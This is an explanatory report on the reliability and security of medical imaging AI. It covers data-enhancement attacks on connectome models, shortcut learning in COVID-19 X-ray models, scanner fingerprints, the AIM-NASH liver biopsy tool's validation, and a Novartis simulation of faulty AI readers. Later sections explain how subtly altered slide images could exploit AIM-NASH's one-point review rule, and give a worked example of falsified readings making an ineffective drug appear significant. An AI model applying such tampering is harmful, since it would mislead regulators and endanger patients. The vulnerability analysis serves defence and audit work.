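Many journals and funders encourage researchers to publish their data and code so that others can repeat the analysis. If someone published an altered dataset like this one with the code, anyone who repeated the analysis would also get 99%, because the inserted pattern is already in the data. The correlation of 0.99 wouldn't help an outsider detect the change, because calculating it requires the original data. Comparing other results might not raise suspicion either. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) describes the Yale group's earlier version of the attack, which worked only for predicting quantities and did not affect other analyses of the same data.

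Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that software that records every version of a dataset would help only if the recording began before the alteration. Checking the training would also fail to expose an enhancement attack, because the training is genuine and only the data are false. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes spot-checking segments of a training run to catch scientists who fabricate part of its record. It does so because three detectors that saw only the submitted statistics ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

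The Yale team suggests repeating the study on an independent dataset. Scans of new people, collected by someone else, would not contain the inserted pattern, so the accuracy of a model trained on the altered data should fall to roughly 50%. This would show that the result does not hold, but not why. Differences in scanners or patients can also keep a result obtained honestly from replicating, and a dishonest researcher could blame the drop on them.

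The attacker in the experiment changed connectivity measures, which researchers compute from scans after correcting for head movement, aligning the brains and smoothing the signal. Rosenblatt and colleagues write that altering the raw scans might be less effective, because these steps could weaken the pattern. They tested the attack only on functional brain imaging, where the deeper BrainNetCNN reached 79% accuracy and the simple models reached 99%. In principle the attack works with any model for which the attacker can compute gradients, including the networks that read X-rays and tissue slides, but the experiment does not show how large or visible the changes to those images would have to be.

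### The same error without a cheat

Brain connectivity studies can also inflate their accuracy by mistake, because a person's connectivity is distinctive enough to identify them. According to *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results*, in a set of 3,843 scans from 1,529 people, the closest match to a scan was another scan of the same person 62.5% of the time. If a researcher treats repeat scans as different people, some people will have scans in both the training set and the test set. The model can then recognise the person and repeat the diagnosis it learned. This is a form of data leakage, an unintended overlap between training and test data. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) studied its effects on connectivity models in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*.

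Keeping each person's scans together prevents that mistake, but a dataset can still contain a shortcut, which is a cue that correlates with the diagnosis and has nothing to do with the disease. The pneumonia model learned a shortcut when it picked up on the difference between two hospitals.

The best-known case dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of model at the University of Washington. Like the earlier groups, they took their COVID-19 images from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 all came from a single American hospital. Anything that differed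 between the two sources, such as the lettering on the film, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

The model had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from these two sources and 0.76 on X-rays from Spain, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues then trained on the Spanish images, where they expected fewer shortcuts because the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. The AUROC was 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the American collection. Even in the Spanish images, the beam had passed from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 X-rays, compared with 4.7% of the others.

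To find the cues, the team used heat maps, which highlighted the lungs, but also the image corners and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then took one X-ray without COVID-19 and replaced its letter marker with one from a COVID-19 image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. Only four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size raised it more. The opposite swap, on a COVID-19 image, lowered the model's confidence but did not change its answer.

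The model had probably learned some real signs of disease as well. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to turn one kind of X-ray into the other, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs along with the markers. They still concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

These models did little direct harm, as far as anyone knows. When the study appeared in a journal, DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. COVID-Net, the network in which Matsuo and Takemoto planted their backdoor, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The greater harm was wasted effort. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review done a year into the pandemic that found no clinically viable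 imaging models for COVID-19, and gives shortcuts as a major reason.

### Images that reveal the machine

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, found cues that are much harder to remove than letters on an X-ray. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. These recordings can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The researchers examined four machines of the same model, and each left its own traces in the images, caused by broken sensors, electrical noise or differences in laser energy.

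They then took calf images from two of the machines, covering 295 people, 142 healthy and 153 with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that is common in the legs. After five corrections for the known faults, a network could still tell which machine had made an image with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a 3 by 3 millimetre square, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98.

Such a fingerprint is harmful only when it correlates with the diagnosis. To measure the effect, the team built training sets of 48 patients and 48 healthy people, with 48 people scanned on each machine, and varied how many of the patients were scanned on machine 2. The healthy people had the opposite split. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the disease. Bender and colleagues calculated it from the same 64 test people, weighted to represent different mixtures.

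| Training patients on machine 2 | Test set has the same link | Test set has no link | Test set has the opposite link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 48 (no link) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 30 of 48 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 36 of 48 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 42 of 48 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 48 of 48 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A stronger link between machine and diagnosis raises the model's score on a test set that shares the link, and the model learns less about the disease. When all the patients are on one machine, the model scores perfectly but has no diagnostic ability. When 30 of the 48 patients are on it, the loss of diagnostic ability is too small to be sure of in 64 people.

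The two machines were different versions of the same model, so part of the fingerprint may come from the version. The team also used small training sets and a difficult diagnosis, which may make a network more likely to rely on a shortcut than it would be on an easier task. A second network, a transformer, behaved the same way.

### What this means for a validation study

When the test images come from the same collection as the training images, a high score means that the model has found something that goes with the label, which could be a tumour, a machine's electrical noise or a pattern that the researcher inserted. Balancing the numbers of sick and healthy people does not help, since every training set in the photoacoustic experiment was balanced this way. A study also needs a similar share of sick people on each machine and separate results for each machine. For the model trained with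 36 of 48 patients on one machine, specificity differed by 50 points between the machines and sensitivity by 31, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

Images from another hospital are a stronger test, but they help detect deliberate enhancement only if the developer has not handled them. A company that inserted a pattern into its own images could add the same pattern to images it obtained from elsewhere.

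External tests may miss shortcuts because two hospitals can share the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. If sicker patients are X-rayed from front to back in both places, a model that has learned the direction of the beam will pass an external test. The researchers therefore recommend checking which parts of the image the model uses.

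Researchers can also check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness. If one of these networks can separate sick patients from healthy ones, its cue is a shortcut in the dataset. The method detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together. It can detect only cues for which someone has trained a network, so it could miss an unknown cue or a pattern designed by an attacker.

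Using a single machine does not remove the problem either. Bender and colleagues note that sensors wear out and manufacturers update the software. If a hospital scans its patients one year and its healthy volunteers the next, the state of the machine will correlate with the diagnosis, and a model could learn to recognize when a scan was taken instead of detecting the disease.

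## An algorithm that scores liver biopsies in drug trials: AIM-NASH

A drug company can use an algorithm's readings as trial results only if regulators trust them. The first algorithm that both European and US drug regulators formally accepted for this use is AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies and is made by the Boston company PathAI. In February 2025 a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a favourable opinion on the tool. In December the FDA (2025) announced that AIM-NASH was the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. Companies can use a qualified tool for its stated purpose without resubmitting the evidence for it with each new drug.

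EMA's 71-page *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers how PathAI built the tool and tested its scores, and how a trial should use them.

### The disease and its scores

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The disease can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer, a transplant or death. Doctors used to call it non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, or NASH, which is why the tool is called AIM-NASH.

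Those outcomes can take years to appear, so trials usually judge a MASH drug by biopsies. A doctor takes a small sample of liver before treatment and another one later, often after 52 weeks. The laboratory stains one slice with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which shows the cells and the fat, and another with trichrome, which shows scar tissue. A pathologist then gives four scores:

| Feature | Scores | What the pathologist assesses |
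|---|---|---|
| Steatosis (fat) | 0–3 | Under 5%, 5–33%, 33–66% or over 66% |
| Lobular inflammation | 0–3 | No clusters of inflammatory cells, fewer than 2, 2–4 or more than 4 per microscope field |
| Ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) | 0–2 | None, few or many |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0–4 | None, limited, more widespread, bands of scar bridging the tissue, cirrhosis |

The first three scores add up to the activity score, which runs from 0 to 8. Trials typically admit patients with an activity score of at least 4, with at least 1 point for each feature, and fibrosis of stage 2 or above. PathAI's briefing document to EMA, *AI-Based Histologic Measurement of NASH (AIM-NASH)* (2023), lists two European endpoints for patients at stage 2 or 3. One is resolution of the disease, which means no ballooning, an inflammation score of no more than 1 and no worsening of fibrosis. The other is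 that fibrosis improves by at least one stage and the disease does not worsen.

### Why pathologists disagree

The scores divide gradual changes into steps, so two pathologists who see almost the same thing can give different scores. Pathologists also disagree about what they see. PathAI asked three liver specialists whether the same 160 small areas of tissue contained ballooned cells. One found them in 44% of the areas, another in 58% and the third in 69%.

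PathAI cites a study of 678 biopsies from the EMMINENCE drug trial. Pathologists agreed on the fibrosis stage 51% of the time and on the activity score 32% of the time. When one pathologist reread 389 biopsies, the fibrosis stage matched the first reading in 72%. Of the enrolled patients, 46.3% had not met the entry criteria in the judgment of at least one of three readers. In simulations, misclassification cut a trial's chance of detecting an effective drug from 90% to 40%. The EMA thought this study looked like a "worst case" because other groups had reported better agreement.

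Researchers usually measure such agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

κ = 1 − (average gap between two sets of scores) / (average gap expected by chance)

κ is 1 when two readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If they differ by 0.4 stages on average and chance alone would give a gap of 1.0, κ is 0.6. Published values for fibrosis range from 0.48 to 0.84.

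Kappa does not show whether a reader's scores are too high or too low. A reader who scores ten slides too high and ten too low can get the same kappa as one who scores all twenty too low, but only the second would make a drug look better if those slides came from treated patients. EMA recognised this limit and asked PathAI for separate rates of false positives and false negatives.

### From tissue maps to scores

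In the first of its two steps, AIM-NASH uses convolutional networks to classify every pixel of the slide, for example as fat, ballooned cells or scar tissue. To develop the networks, PathAI used 6,227 H&E slides and 6,215 trichrome slides from six trials of MASH drugs. It added slides from patients with hepatitis B or a disease of the bile ducts so that the networks would learn to tell these conditions apart. Pathologists, 76 in all, made 116,346 annotations by outlining features on the slides, and PathAI trained the networks on about 500,000 small patches cut from these areas. A separate network marks folds, blur and other artefacts so that the tool can leave them out.

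The second step turns the tissue map into scores. The software groups the map into clusters and links them in a graph, a network of points and connections, which preserves some of the layout of the tissue. Graph neural networks, designed for data of this form, then predict the four scores. They learned from 1,530 H&E slides and 1,292 trichrome slides that ten pathologists had scored. Since the ten disagreed, PathAI had the model learn each one's habits:

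score from pathologist *k* = *f*(slide) + *b*ₖ

Here *f*(slide) is the model's estimate and *b*ₖ is the pathologist's bias. If one of the ten tends to score ballooning 0.4 points too high, training can assign the 0.4 to *b*ₖ. The finished tool uses only *f*(slide).

PathAI's staff reviewed about 10% of each contributor's early annotations. If a contributor often got a feature wrong, they discarded that contributor's work on it. This would catch careless annotators more reliably than a dishonest one who did good work at first. But annotators supplied only outlines and labels, about 1,500 each on average, and could not add a trigger to the slides. Planting a backdoor like the one used on COVID-Net would also require altering the images.

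During training, PathAI also rotated and cropped the patches, varied their colours and added random noise. These changes prepare a network for differences between laboratories, but they are not adversarial training. After the networks passed tests on slides from three other trials, PathAI locked the tool and began the formal validation.

### Validation against expert panels

For the main study, the company used 1,501 biopsies from three finished drug trials. A panel of two specialists read each biopsy, with a third settling disagreements, and the study treated the panel's score as correct. At least three other pathologists from a group of eight scored each biopsy unassisted, and one from a group of six scored it with AIM-NASH. To pass, the assisted scores needed a kappa (a measure of agreement) against the panel no more than 0.1 below that of the unassisted scores. The table gives each method's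 kappa against the panel.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The tool passed on all four features and was clearly better than unaided readers on inflammation and ballooning, the two that pathologists find hardest. It made almost no difference to the scoring of steatosis or fibrosis.

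The last two columns are nearly identical, so pathologists' review hardly changed how well the tool's scores matched the panel's. This is reassuring for good images, but it also means that the final score depends almost entirely on the image the algorithm receives. The study gives little evidence that a reviewer would correct a score based on a bad image.

Many recent trials used panels instead of single readers, which set a harder standard. The EMA asked for a comparison with a panel, and AIM-NASH did slightly worse than a second panel would have done, though within the margin of 0.1. PathAI (2025) still advertises the tool as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". The FDA makes the more modest claim that assisted scores matched the experts about as well as individual pathologists did.

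AIM-NASH is more consistent than pathologists. It gave the same answer every time it read the same file. The fibrosis stage matched 93% of the time when a laboratory rescanned the slides on the same scanner on different days, and 87% of the time when three laboratories scanned them. Pairs of pathologists matched 62% of the time. Ordinary rescanning still changed some patients' fibrosis stage, and a small deliberate shift could go unnoticed among these changes.

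PathAI also applied the algorithm, without a pathologist, to slides from trials that had already reported results. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the activity score fell by at least 2 points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo when AIM-NASH scored the slides, compared with 56% and 26% when the trial's central reader did. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the algorithm's scores showed a statistically significant benefit that the pathologists' scores had not. In a semaglutide trial, the algorithm's scores made the lower doses look less effective. Because the changes went in both directions, the EMA saw no sign of systematic bias.

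The opinion is less conclusive about fibrosis. Pathologists using AIM-NASH were about 9 points better than unaided readers at recognising patients at stage 2 or 3, but about 9 points worse at ruling those stages out. The tool therefore places more patients in the group that trials want to enrol. Very mild disease was also rare in the test set, with under 1% of biopsies at fibrosis stage 0.

### What qualification permits

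Under the European opinion, one central pathologist using AIM-NASH can select patients for phase 2 and phase 3 trials and score their biopsies for the endpoints. The qualification covers only the locked version of the tool and only slides scanned on one scanner model, the Aperio AT2. When a drug company applies for approval of a drug tested with AIM-NASH, it must report every change made to the algorithm after the qualification, including minor ones. Major changes may require a new qualification.

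PathAI has renamed AIM-NASH as AIM-MASH AI Assist. In December 2025, the company announced that it was the only AI-assisted tool of its kind qualified by both the FDA and the EMA. At least one competitor, Histoindex, has taken an early step towards FDA qualification. Its letter of intent, *Second Harmonic Generation (SHG) and Machine-Learning based Model*, is for software that measures liver scarring on unstained tissue.

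MASH trials may also come to rely less on biopsy slides. In August 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted a letter of intent for liver stiffness as a possible endpoint. A device measures stiffness by sending vibrations through the skin. Biopsies remain important for now. Two MASH drugs were already approved when the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*.

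### From the biopsy to the signed score

The company's briefing document and the user manual, PathAI's *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), describe what happens to a slide. The last column is inferred from the checks these documents describe.

| Step | Who handles it | Check | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
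| Biopsy and staining | Hospital, trial laboratory | Laboratory accreditation; quality of tissue and stain | A good slide from the wrong patient or visit |
| Scanning | Laboratory technician | Sharpness, with a rescan if needed | A good scan of the wrong slide |
| Upload | Laboratory staff | Secure login; file format, scanner make and model, pixel size | A file with altered pixels |
| Scoring | PathAI's cloud system | Masking of folds, blur and other artefacts | Noise computed to change the tissue map |
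| Review | One pathologist | Image quality, signs of other diseases, the four scores | A realistic forgery, or a score that is wrong by one point |
| Endpoint | Drug company | The trial's own procedures | Any error in the signed score |

The automatic checks at upload test whether a file is compatible with the software. The software accepts only one file format and a narrow range of pixel sizes, and it blocks scans from another manufacturer. If only the scanner model looks wrong, it shows a warning and continues. Someone who changed the pixels and saved the file with its original format and scanner details would trigger none of these checks. The checks do not compare the image with a hash or signature made at the scanner, although the platform that hosts the algorithm may have further protections. PathAI makes each site responsible for the security of its own network, and the devices and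 passwords in the Israeli hospital test were exposed on the hospital's network.

Staff can also replace a slide they consider inadequate and run the algorithm again, which is sensible if the sample is torn or blurred. But a new scan sometimes produces a different stage, so unless the trial limits reruns and keeps every result, staff could rerun slides until they got a better score.

The pathologist first confirms that the sample is liver and that the image is good enough to read. The pathologist then sees the scores and can switch on coloured overlays that show where the algorithm found fat, inflammation, ballooning or scarring. These overlays might expose an attack. If noise made the networks misclassify healthy tissue as scar, orange patches could appear where the pathologist sees no scar. But an attacker might avoid detection, because the scoring networks receive probabilities for each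 pixel, and these can shift without changing the overlay's colours. In the validation study, the pathologists rated the overlays useful only about 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the feature.

Blinding limits what an outsider could gain by tampering with biopsy images. In these trials, whoever reads a biopsy knows neither which treatment the patient received nor whether the biopsy was taken before or after treatment. The staff who upload the slides could pick out the later biopsies, because they attach a code that captures each slide's time point. But making all the later biopsies look healthier would help the placebo group as much as the treated group, so to favour the drug a cheat would also have to know who received it.

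A forged image that shows less scarring would mislead both the algorithm and the pathologist. Pathology has an advantage over CT here because the laboratory can rescan the original glass slide. Rescanning would reveal a change to the image file but not a switched slide.

### The one-point rule

If the pathologist's score is within one point of the algorithm's, the scores count as agreeing and the algorithm's score stands. If they differ by two points or more, the pathologist rejects the algorithm's score and a second pathologist reviews that feature. If the two pathologists agree, their score is final. Otherwise they discuss the case, and the first pathologist decides the final score.

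In the validation study, the pathologist's score differed from the algorithm's by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. Gaps of two points occurred in 0.27% of cases for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis. The rule kept the algorithm's score when the gap was one point, which helps explain why pathologists using the tool agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa between 0.91 and 1.

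PathAI introduced the rule to reduce individual bias and inconsistency. Experts often differ by a point on the same slide, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that the algorithm is wrong, and letting each reader correct such gaps would bring back the variation the tool is meant to remove. But a difference of one fibrosis stage can decide whether a patient counts as a success.

Suppose a patient has stage 3 fibrosis before treatment and still has it a year later. Someone alters the second image so that the algorithm reads stage 2. The pathologist sees stage 3, but the two readings differ by only one stage, so stage 2 goes into the record and the patient counts as improved if the other scores have not worsened.

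Small shifts can also add up:

| | True score | Recorded score | Gap | Second review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrosis before treatment | 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Fibrosis after treatment | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ballooning after treatment | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Inflammation after treatment | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |

In this example, fibrosis appears to have improved by two stages and the disease appears to have resolved, although the patient's liver has not changed. Errors can also affect enrolment, where three one-point errors can raise the activity score from 3 to 6 and admit an ineligible patient.

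The rule does catch large errors, such as cirrhosis that the algorithm reads as stage 2. Ballooning has only three grades, so there the rule catches only cases where the algorithm confuses "none" with "many". It also works only if the pathologist sees the true tissue. Faint noise leaves the tissue looking the same, so the first reader can object to the algorithm's score and the second can confirm the objection. If the image is forged, both readers see the same false tissue.

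EMA was also concerned that, under the rule, final scores would come from the algorithm for most slides but from two people for the rejected ones. It advised drug companies to check whether the drug's apparent effect depends on which kind of score they use for the rejected slides. That analysis leaves out slides with one-point gaps, and a careful attacker would keep the gaps that small.

Monitoring might detect tampered images. PathAI plans to collect cases from trials, compare the tool's scores with those of a consensus panel and investigate significant changes in how often they differ by one or two points. If one-point gaps normally occur in 20% of biopsies, 300 biopsies would produce about 60, and chance would often move that number by about 7. Ten tampered images would add about 8 gaps, which is hard to tell from chance, while thirty would add about 24, which would be easier to detect.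 A more sensitive test would count how often the tool scores above or below the panel, separately for treated and placebo patients, because ordinary errors should not favour one group.

### Tampering and earlier attacks on slide models

EMA's opinion does not describe any test with deliberately altered images. PathAI tested the algorithm on its own, its installation on the trial platform, the digital slides against glass, the overlays and the full workflow with a pathologist, all using genuine slides with ordinary variation in staining and scanning. EMA listed unfamiliar artefacts, stains and scanners among the limitations, but considered them relatively unimportant because a qualified pathologist is always involved. That reasoning is weaker for tampering, because the reviewers barely changed the tool's accuracy and the rule prevents them from correcting a one-point error.

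Neither the EMA's opinion nor the FDA's announcement mentions an attack on AIM-NASH. This is limited reassurance, because an attack that changed a score by one point would look like an ordinary disagreement.

Researchers have attacked other models that read tissue slides. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested networks that distinguish subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer. Convolutional networks were highly vulnerable to both white-box and black-box attacks. Vision transformers were about as accurate on clean slides and far harder to fool. Adversarial training helped the convolutional networks, but only if the defender knew what kind of attack to expect.

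The 2022 tests suggested that switching from convolutional networks to transformers might largely solve the problem. That now looks too optimistic, because the single noise pattern published in 2025 disrupts several pathology foundation models, and most such models are transformers. AIM-NASH's tissue maps come from convolutional networks, which did worse in the 2022 tests.

An outsider would still face obstacles, because PathAI has not made the networks public and used slides from private trials to train those that recognise tissue, starting from random weights. In the closest comparable experiment, by Bortsova and colleagues on lymph node images, an attacker with similarly little knowledge still did moderate damage to a model trained from random weights. But that model made a yes-or-no decision about a small tile. An attack on AIM-NASH would have to change enough of a whole slide to alter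 a score, though a change of one stage might be enough to affect a trial endpoint.

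## What a bad algorithm does to a trial's result: the Novartis stress test

When a pathologist's score is within a point of AIM-NASH's, the algorithm's score goes into the trial record. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) at the drug company Novartis used deliberately bad models to test two arrangements that give an algorithm less weight. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, they simulated new readings of the spinal X-rays from two completed trials of secukinumab, a Novartis antibody, and compared the results with those of human readers alone.

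### The spinal score

The first trial, MEASURE 1, enrolled 371 people with ankylosing spondylitis, a disease in which inflammation can make new bone grow between the vertebrae until they fuse. To measure the damage, a radiologist grades 24 vertebral corners on side-view X-rays of the neck and lower back. A corner scores 0 if it is normal, 1 if it is eroded, hardened or squared off, 2 if it has a bony spur, and 3 if it is joined to the next vertebra by a complete bridge of bone, so the total runs from 0 to 72. In MEASURE 1, 81% of the corners were normal. The endpoint was the rise in the total over two years.

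According to Braun, Baraliakos and colleagues in *Effect of secukinumab on clinical and radiographic outcomes in ankylosing spondylitis*, two central readers originally scored every X-ray without knowing the treatment or which image came first, and the trial used the average of their scores. The two then reread together the 5% of cases on which they had differed most. Their agreement on how much patients had changed was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

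The second trial, PREVENT, enrolled 555 people with a milder form of the disease, in which X-rays do not yet show definite damage to the joints at the base of the spine. According to Chen and colleagues, more than 90% of these patients had a spinal score of zero. PREVENT therefore tested whether an algorithm trained on MEASURE 1 would work on very different patients.

### Three ways to combine readers

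The Novartis team compared three set-ups:

- **Two human readers.** Both score every patient. If their totals disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further reading that helps settle the score.
- **AI as independent reader.** The algorithm replaces the second human, and its score counts towards the final one.
- **AI as supporting reader.** The algorithm checks the first human. If the two totals agree, the human's score stands and nobody else reads the images. If they disagree, a second human reads them, and the case continues as in ordinary double reading. The algorithm's score never enters the final one.

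The supporting-reader design came from breast cancer screening. Ng, Glocker and colleagues tested it on 280,594 past screening cases in *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023). The design removed the need for a second human reader in up to 87% of cases without making screening worse.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm finds and labels the vertebrae, and then two ResNet-152 networks grade the corners. Its balanced accuracy, the share of corners graded correctly within each of the four grades, averaged across the grades, was 65%, which the team calls moderate. If the algorithm could not produce a score, the simulation counted the case as a disagreement and assigned at least two human readers.

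The table shows the reading work in MEASURE 1 with this trained algorithm. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages, with the first human's reading counted as 1.

| Set-up | Patients needing a second human | Patients needing arbitration | Total cost if arbitration costs 1 reading | Total cost if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 100% | 48.92% | 2.49 | 4.45 |
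| AI as independent reader | 0% | 59.83% | 1.60 | 3.99 |
| AI as supporting reader | 59.83% | 39.17% | 1.99 | 3.56 |

Using AI as an independent reader reduced second readings but sent more cases to arbitration. It is the cheapest option when arbitration costs no more than an ordinary reading. Once arbitration costs about three times as much as an ordinary reading, using AI as a supporting reader is cheaper. The supporting reader saves about 20% compared with two human readers, whatever arbitration costs. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn of the same shift from second readings to arbitration in screening.

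These savings may not carry over to real trials. The simulation sent almost half of the cases to arbitration even when both readers were human, whereas the original trials reread only the most discrepant 5% of spinal X-rays and so needed little more than two readings per patient. A simulation also cannot show how second readers would behave if they saw only disputed cases, which Ng and colleagues left for further research.

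### Random scores and constant zeros

Chen and colleagues then replaced the trained algorithm with two untrained ones. One gave each corner a random grade from 0 to 3, and the other graded every corner 0.

The mean score per patient was 10.01 with two human readers, 10.09 with the trained algorithm as an independent reader, and 9.81 with it as a supporting reader. With a random model, the mean rose to 18.90 when the model was an independent reader but stayed close to the human result when it was a supporting reader.

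The size of the error is easy to reconstruct. Random grades average 1.5, so 24 corners add up to about 36. Such a total disagrees with nearly every human reading and sends the case to arbitration. If the final score is the average of two human readings and the random one, it comes to

(10 + 36 + 10) / 3 ≈ 18.7

which is close to the reported 18.90. The extra human reading dilutes the random score without removing it. Since the random score adds roughly the same amount at both visits, it mostly cancels out of the *rise* in the score. But a real difference between the arms would shrink by a third, because only two of the three readings would contain it.

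With AI as supporting reader, the random model did little harm because it was so obviously wrong. Its totals would usually fall between 25 and 47, far above those of most patients, so nearly every case went to a second human. The process became ordinary double reading and saved almost no human work.

The always-zero model's errors are less conspicuous than the random model's and harder to contain, because it agrees with the first reader whenever that reader finds nothing. In MEASURE 1 it distorted the mean score much less than the random model did, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute to the large share of normal corners. In PREVENT, where most patients scored zero, it would confirm most first readings, including those in which the reader had overlooked a new spur. The trial would save a great deal of money but would in effect have a single reader for most of its patients.

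Even the trained model had some influence of this kind. Its scores never entered the final ones, but they determined which readings were checked. Two humans disagreed enough to need arbitration in 48.92% of cases, compared with 39.17% when AI was the supporting reader. If the simulation used the same human readings and threshold in both set-ups, then in about 10% of patients the algorithm agreed with the human reader closely enough to avoid arbitration where a second human would not have.

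### The effect on the two trials

Chen and colleagues also recalculated the trial results. The table gives the average rise in the spinal score over two years.

| Reading | MEASURE 1, drug from the start | MEASURE 1, placebo first | PREVENT, drug from the start | PREVENT, placebo first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Two human readers | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
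| AI as independent reader | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| AI as supporting reader | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In MEASURE 1, the gap between the arms was 0.27 or 0.28 in all three simulated set-ups. The independent reader gave slightly higher scores than two humans did, but by similar amounts in both arms and at both visits.

In PREVENT, the independent reader raised the average starting score from about 0.8 to about 1.2. It also made patients on the drug appear to worsen and those who began on placebo appear to improve. The standard deviation of the results roughly tripled, from about 0.5 to about 1.5. Because the number of patients a trial needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, a trial read this way would need about nine times as many patients to detect the same effect. The supporting reader's results were much closer to the human ones.

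No difference between the arms was statistically significant in either the original trials or the simulations. Chen and colleagues therefore report that every set-up reached the same conclusion as the trials, but they reject the independent reader because its scores were distorted.

### Why a null result is a weak test

Neither trial was likely to find a difference on this endpoint. In MEASURE 1, the placebo patients switched to secukinumab after 16 or 24 weeks, so by the two-year X-ray both arms had been on the drug for at least 80 weeks. *Two-year imaging outcomes from a phase 3 randomized trial of secukinumab* (Braun, Blanco and colleagues, 2023) reports that practically everyone in PREVENT received the drug from week 52. Both trials therefore compared starting the drug early with starting it late. The drug did relieve symptoms, which was PREVENT's main endpoint, while the spinal score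 was exploratory.

*Spinal radiographic progression over 2 years in ankylosing spondylitis patients* also found no clear difference between MEASURE 1 patients and an earlier group who had never taken this class of drug. The score rose by 0.55 in the MEASURE 1 patients and by 0.89 in the earlier group, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.19). A trial would need about 2,400 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the original MEASURE 1 results.

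A trial can still find "no difference" when its X-rays are read very badly. If the always-zero model had read every X-ray on its own, both arms would have shown a rise of exactly 0, and the trial would have reached its original conclusion. Reproducing a null result therefore doesn't show whether a set-up would preserve a drug's effect or erase it.

The evidence on the bad models is even weaker. Chen and colleagues report how these models affect reading costs and mean scores, but the treatment effects in the table come from the trained algorithm. This hardly matters for the random model with AI as supporting reader, since two humans read nearly every case, but it matters more for the always-zero model.

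A trial with a clear effect on images would be a better test. When AIM-NASH rescored the resmetirom liver biopsies, the drug's advantage over placebo shrank but did not disappear.

### Errors in both arms, or in one

According to *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, judging outcomes poorly can bias a trial or reduce its power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Bad algorithms mostly reduce power, because a random model judges outcomes the same way in both arms, whereas an attacker would try to bias the result.

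Suppose a trial has 200 patients in each arm, and the images show a response to treatment in 60 patients on the drug and 60 on placebo. The drug does nothing. Someone then changes 19 readings from "no response" to "response", all in the treated arm, so that the count becomes 79 against 60. The usual test divides the difference in response rates by its standard error, the size of difference that chance typically produces:

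*z* = (0.395 − 0.300) / √(0.3475 × 0.6525 × 2/200) = 0.095 / 0.0476 ≈ 2.0

The response rate in the two arms combined is 0.3475, and 0.6525 is the proportion who did not respond. A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so the ineffective drug now appears to work. Eighteen changes would not have been enough, and a more conservative version of the test would require 20.

The table compares this with errors that fall on both arms.

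| Case | Responders on the drug | Responders on placebo | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless drug, correct readings | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Useless drug, 19 false responders on the drug only | 79 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Useless drug, 19 false responders in each arm | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Effective drug, correct readings | 90 | 60 | 3.1 |
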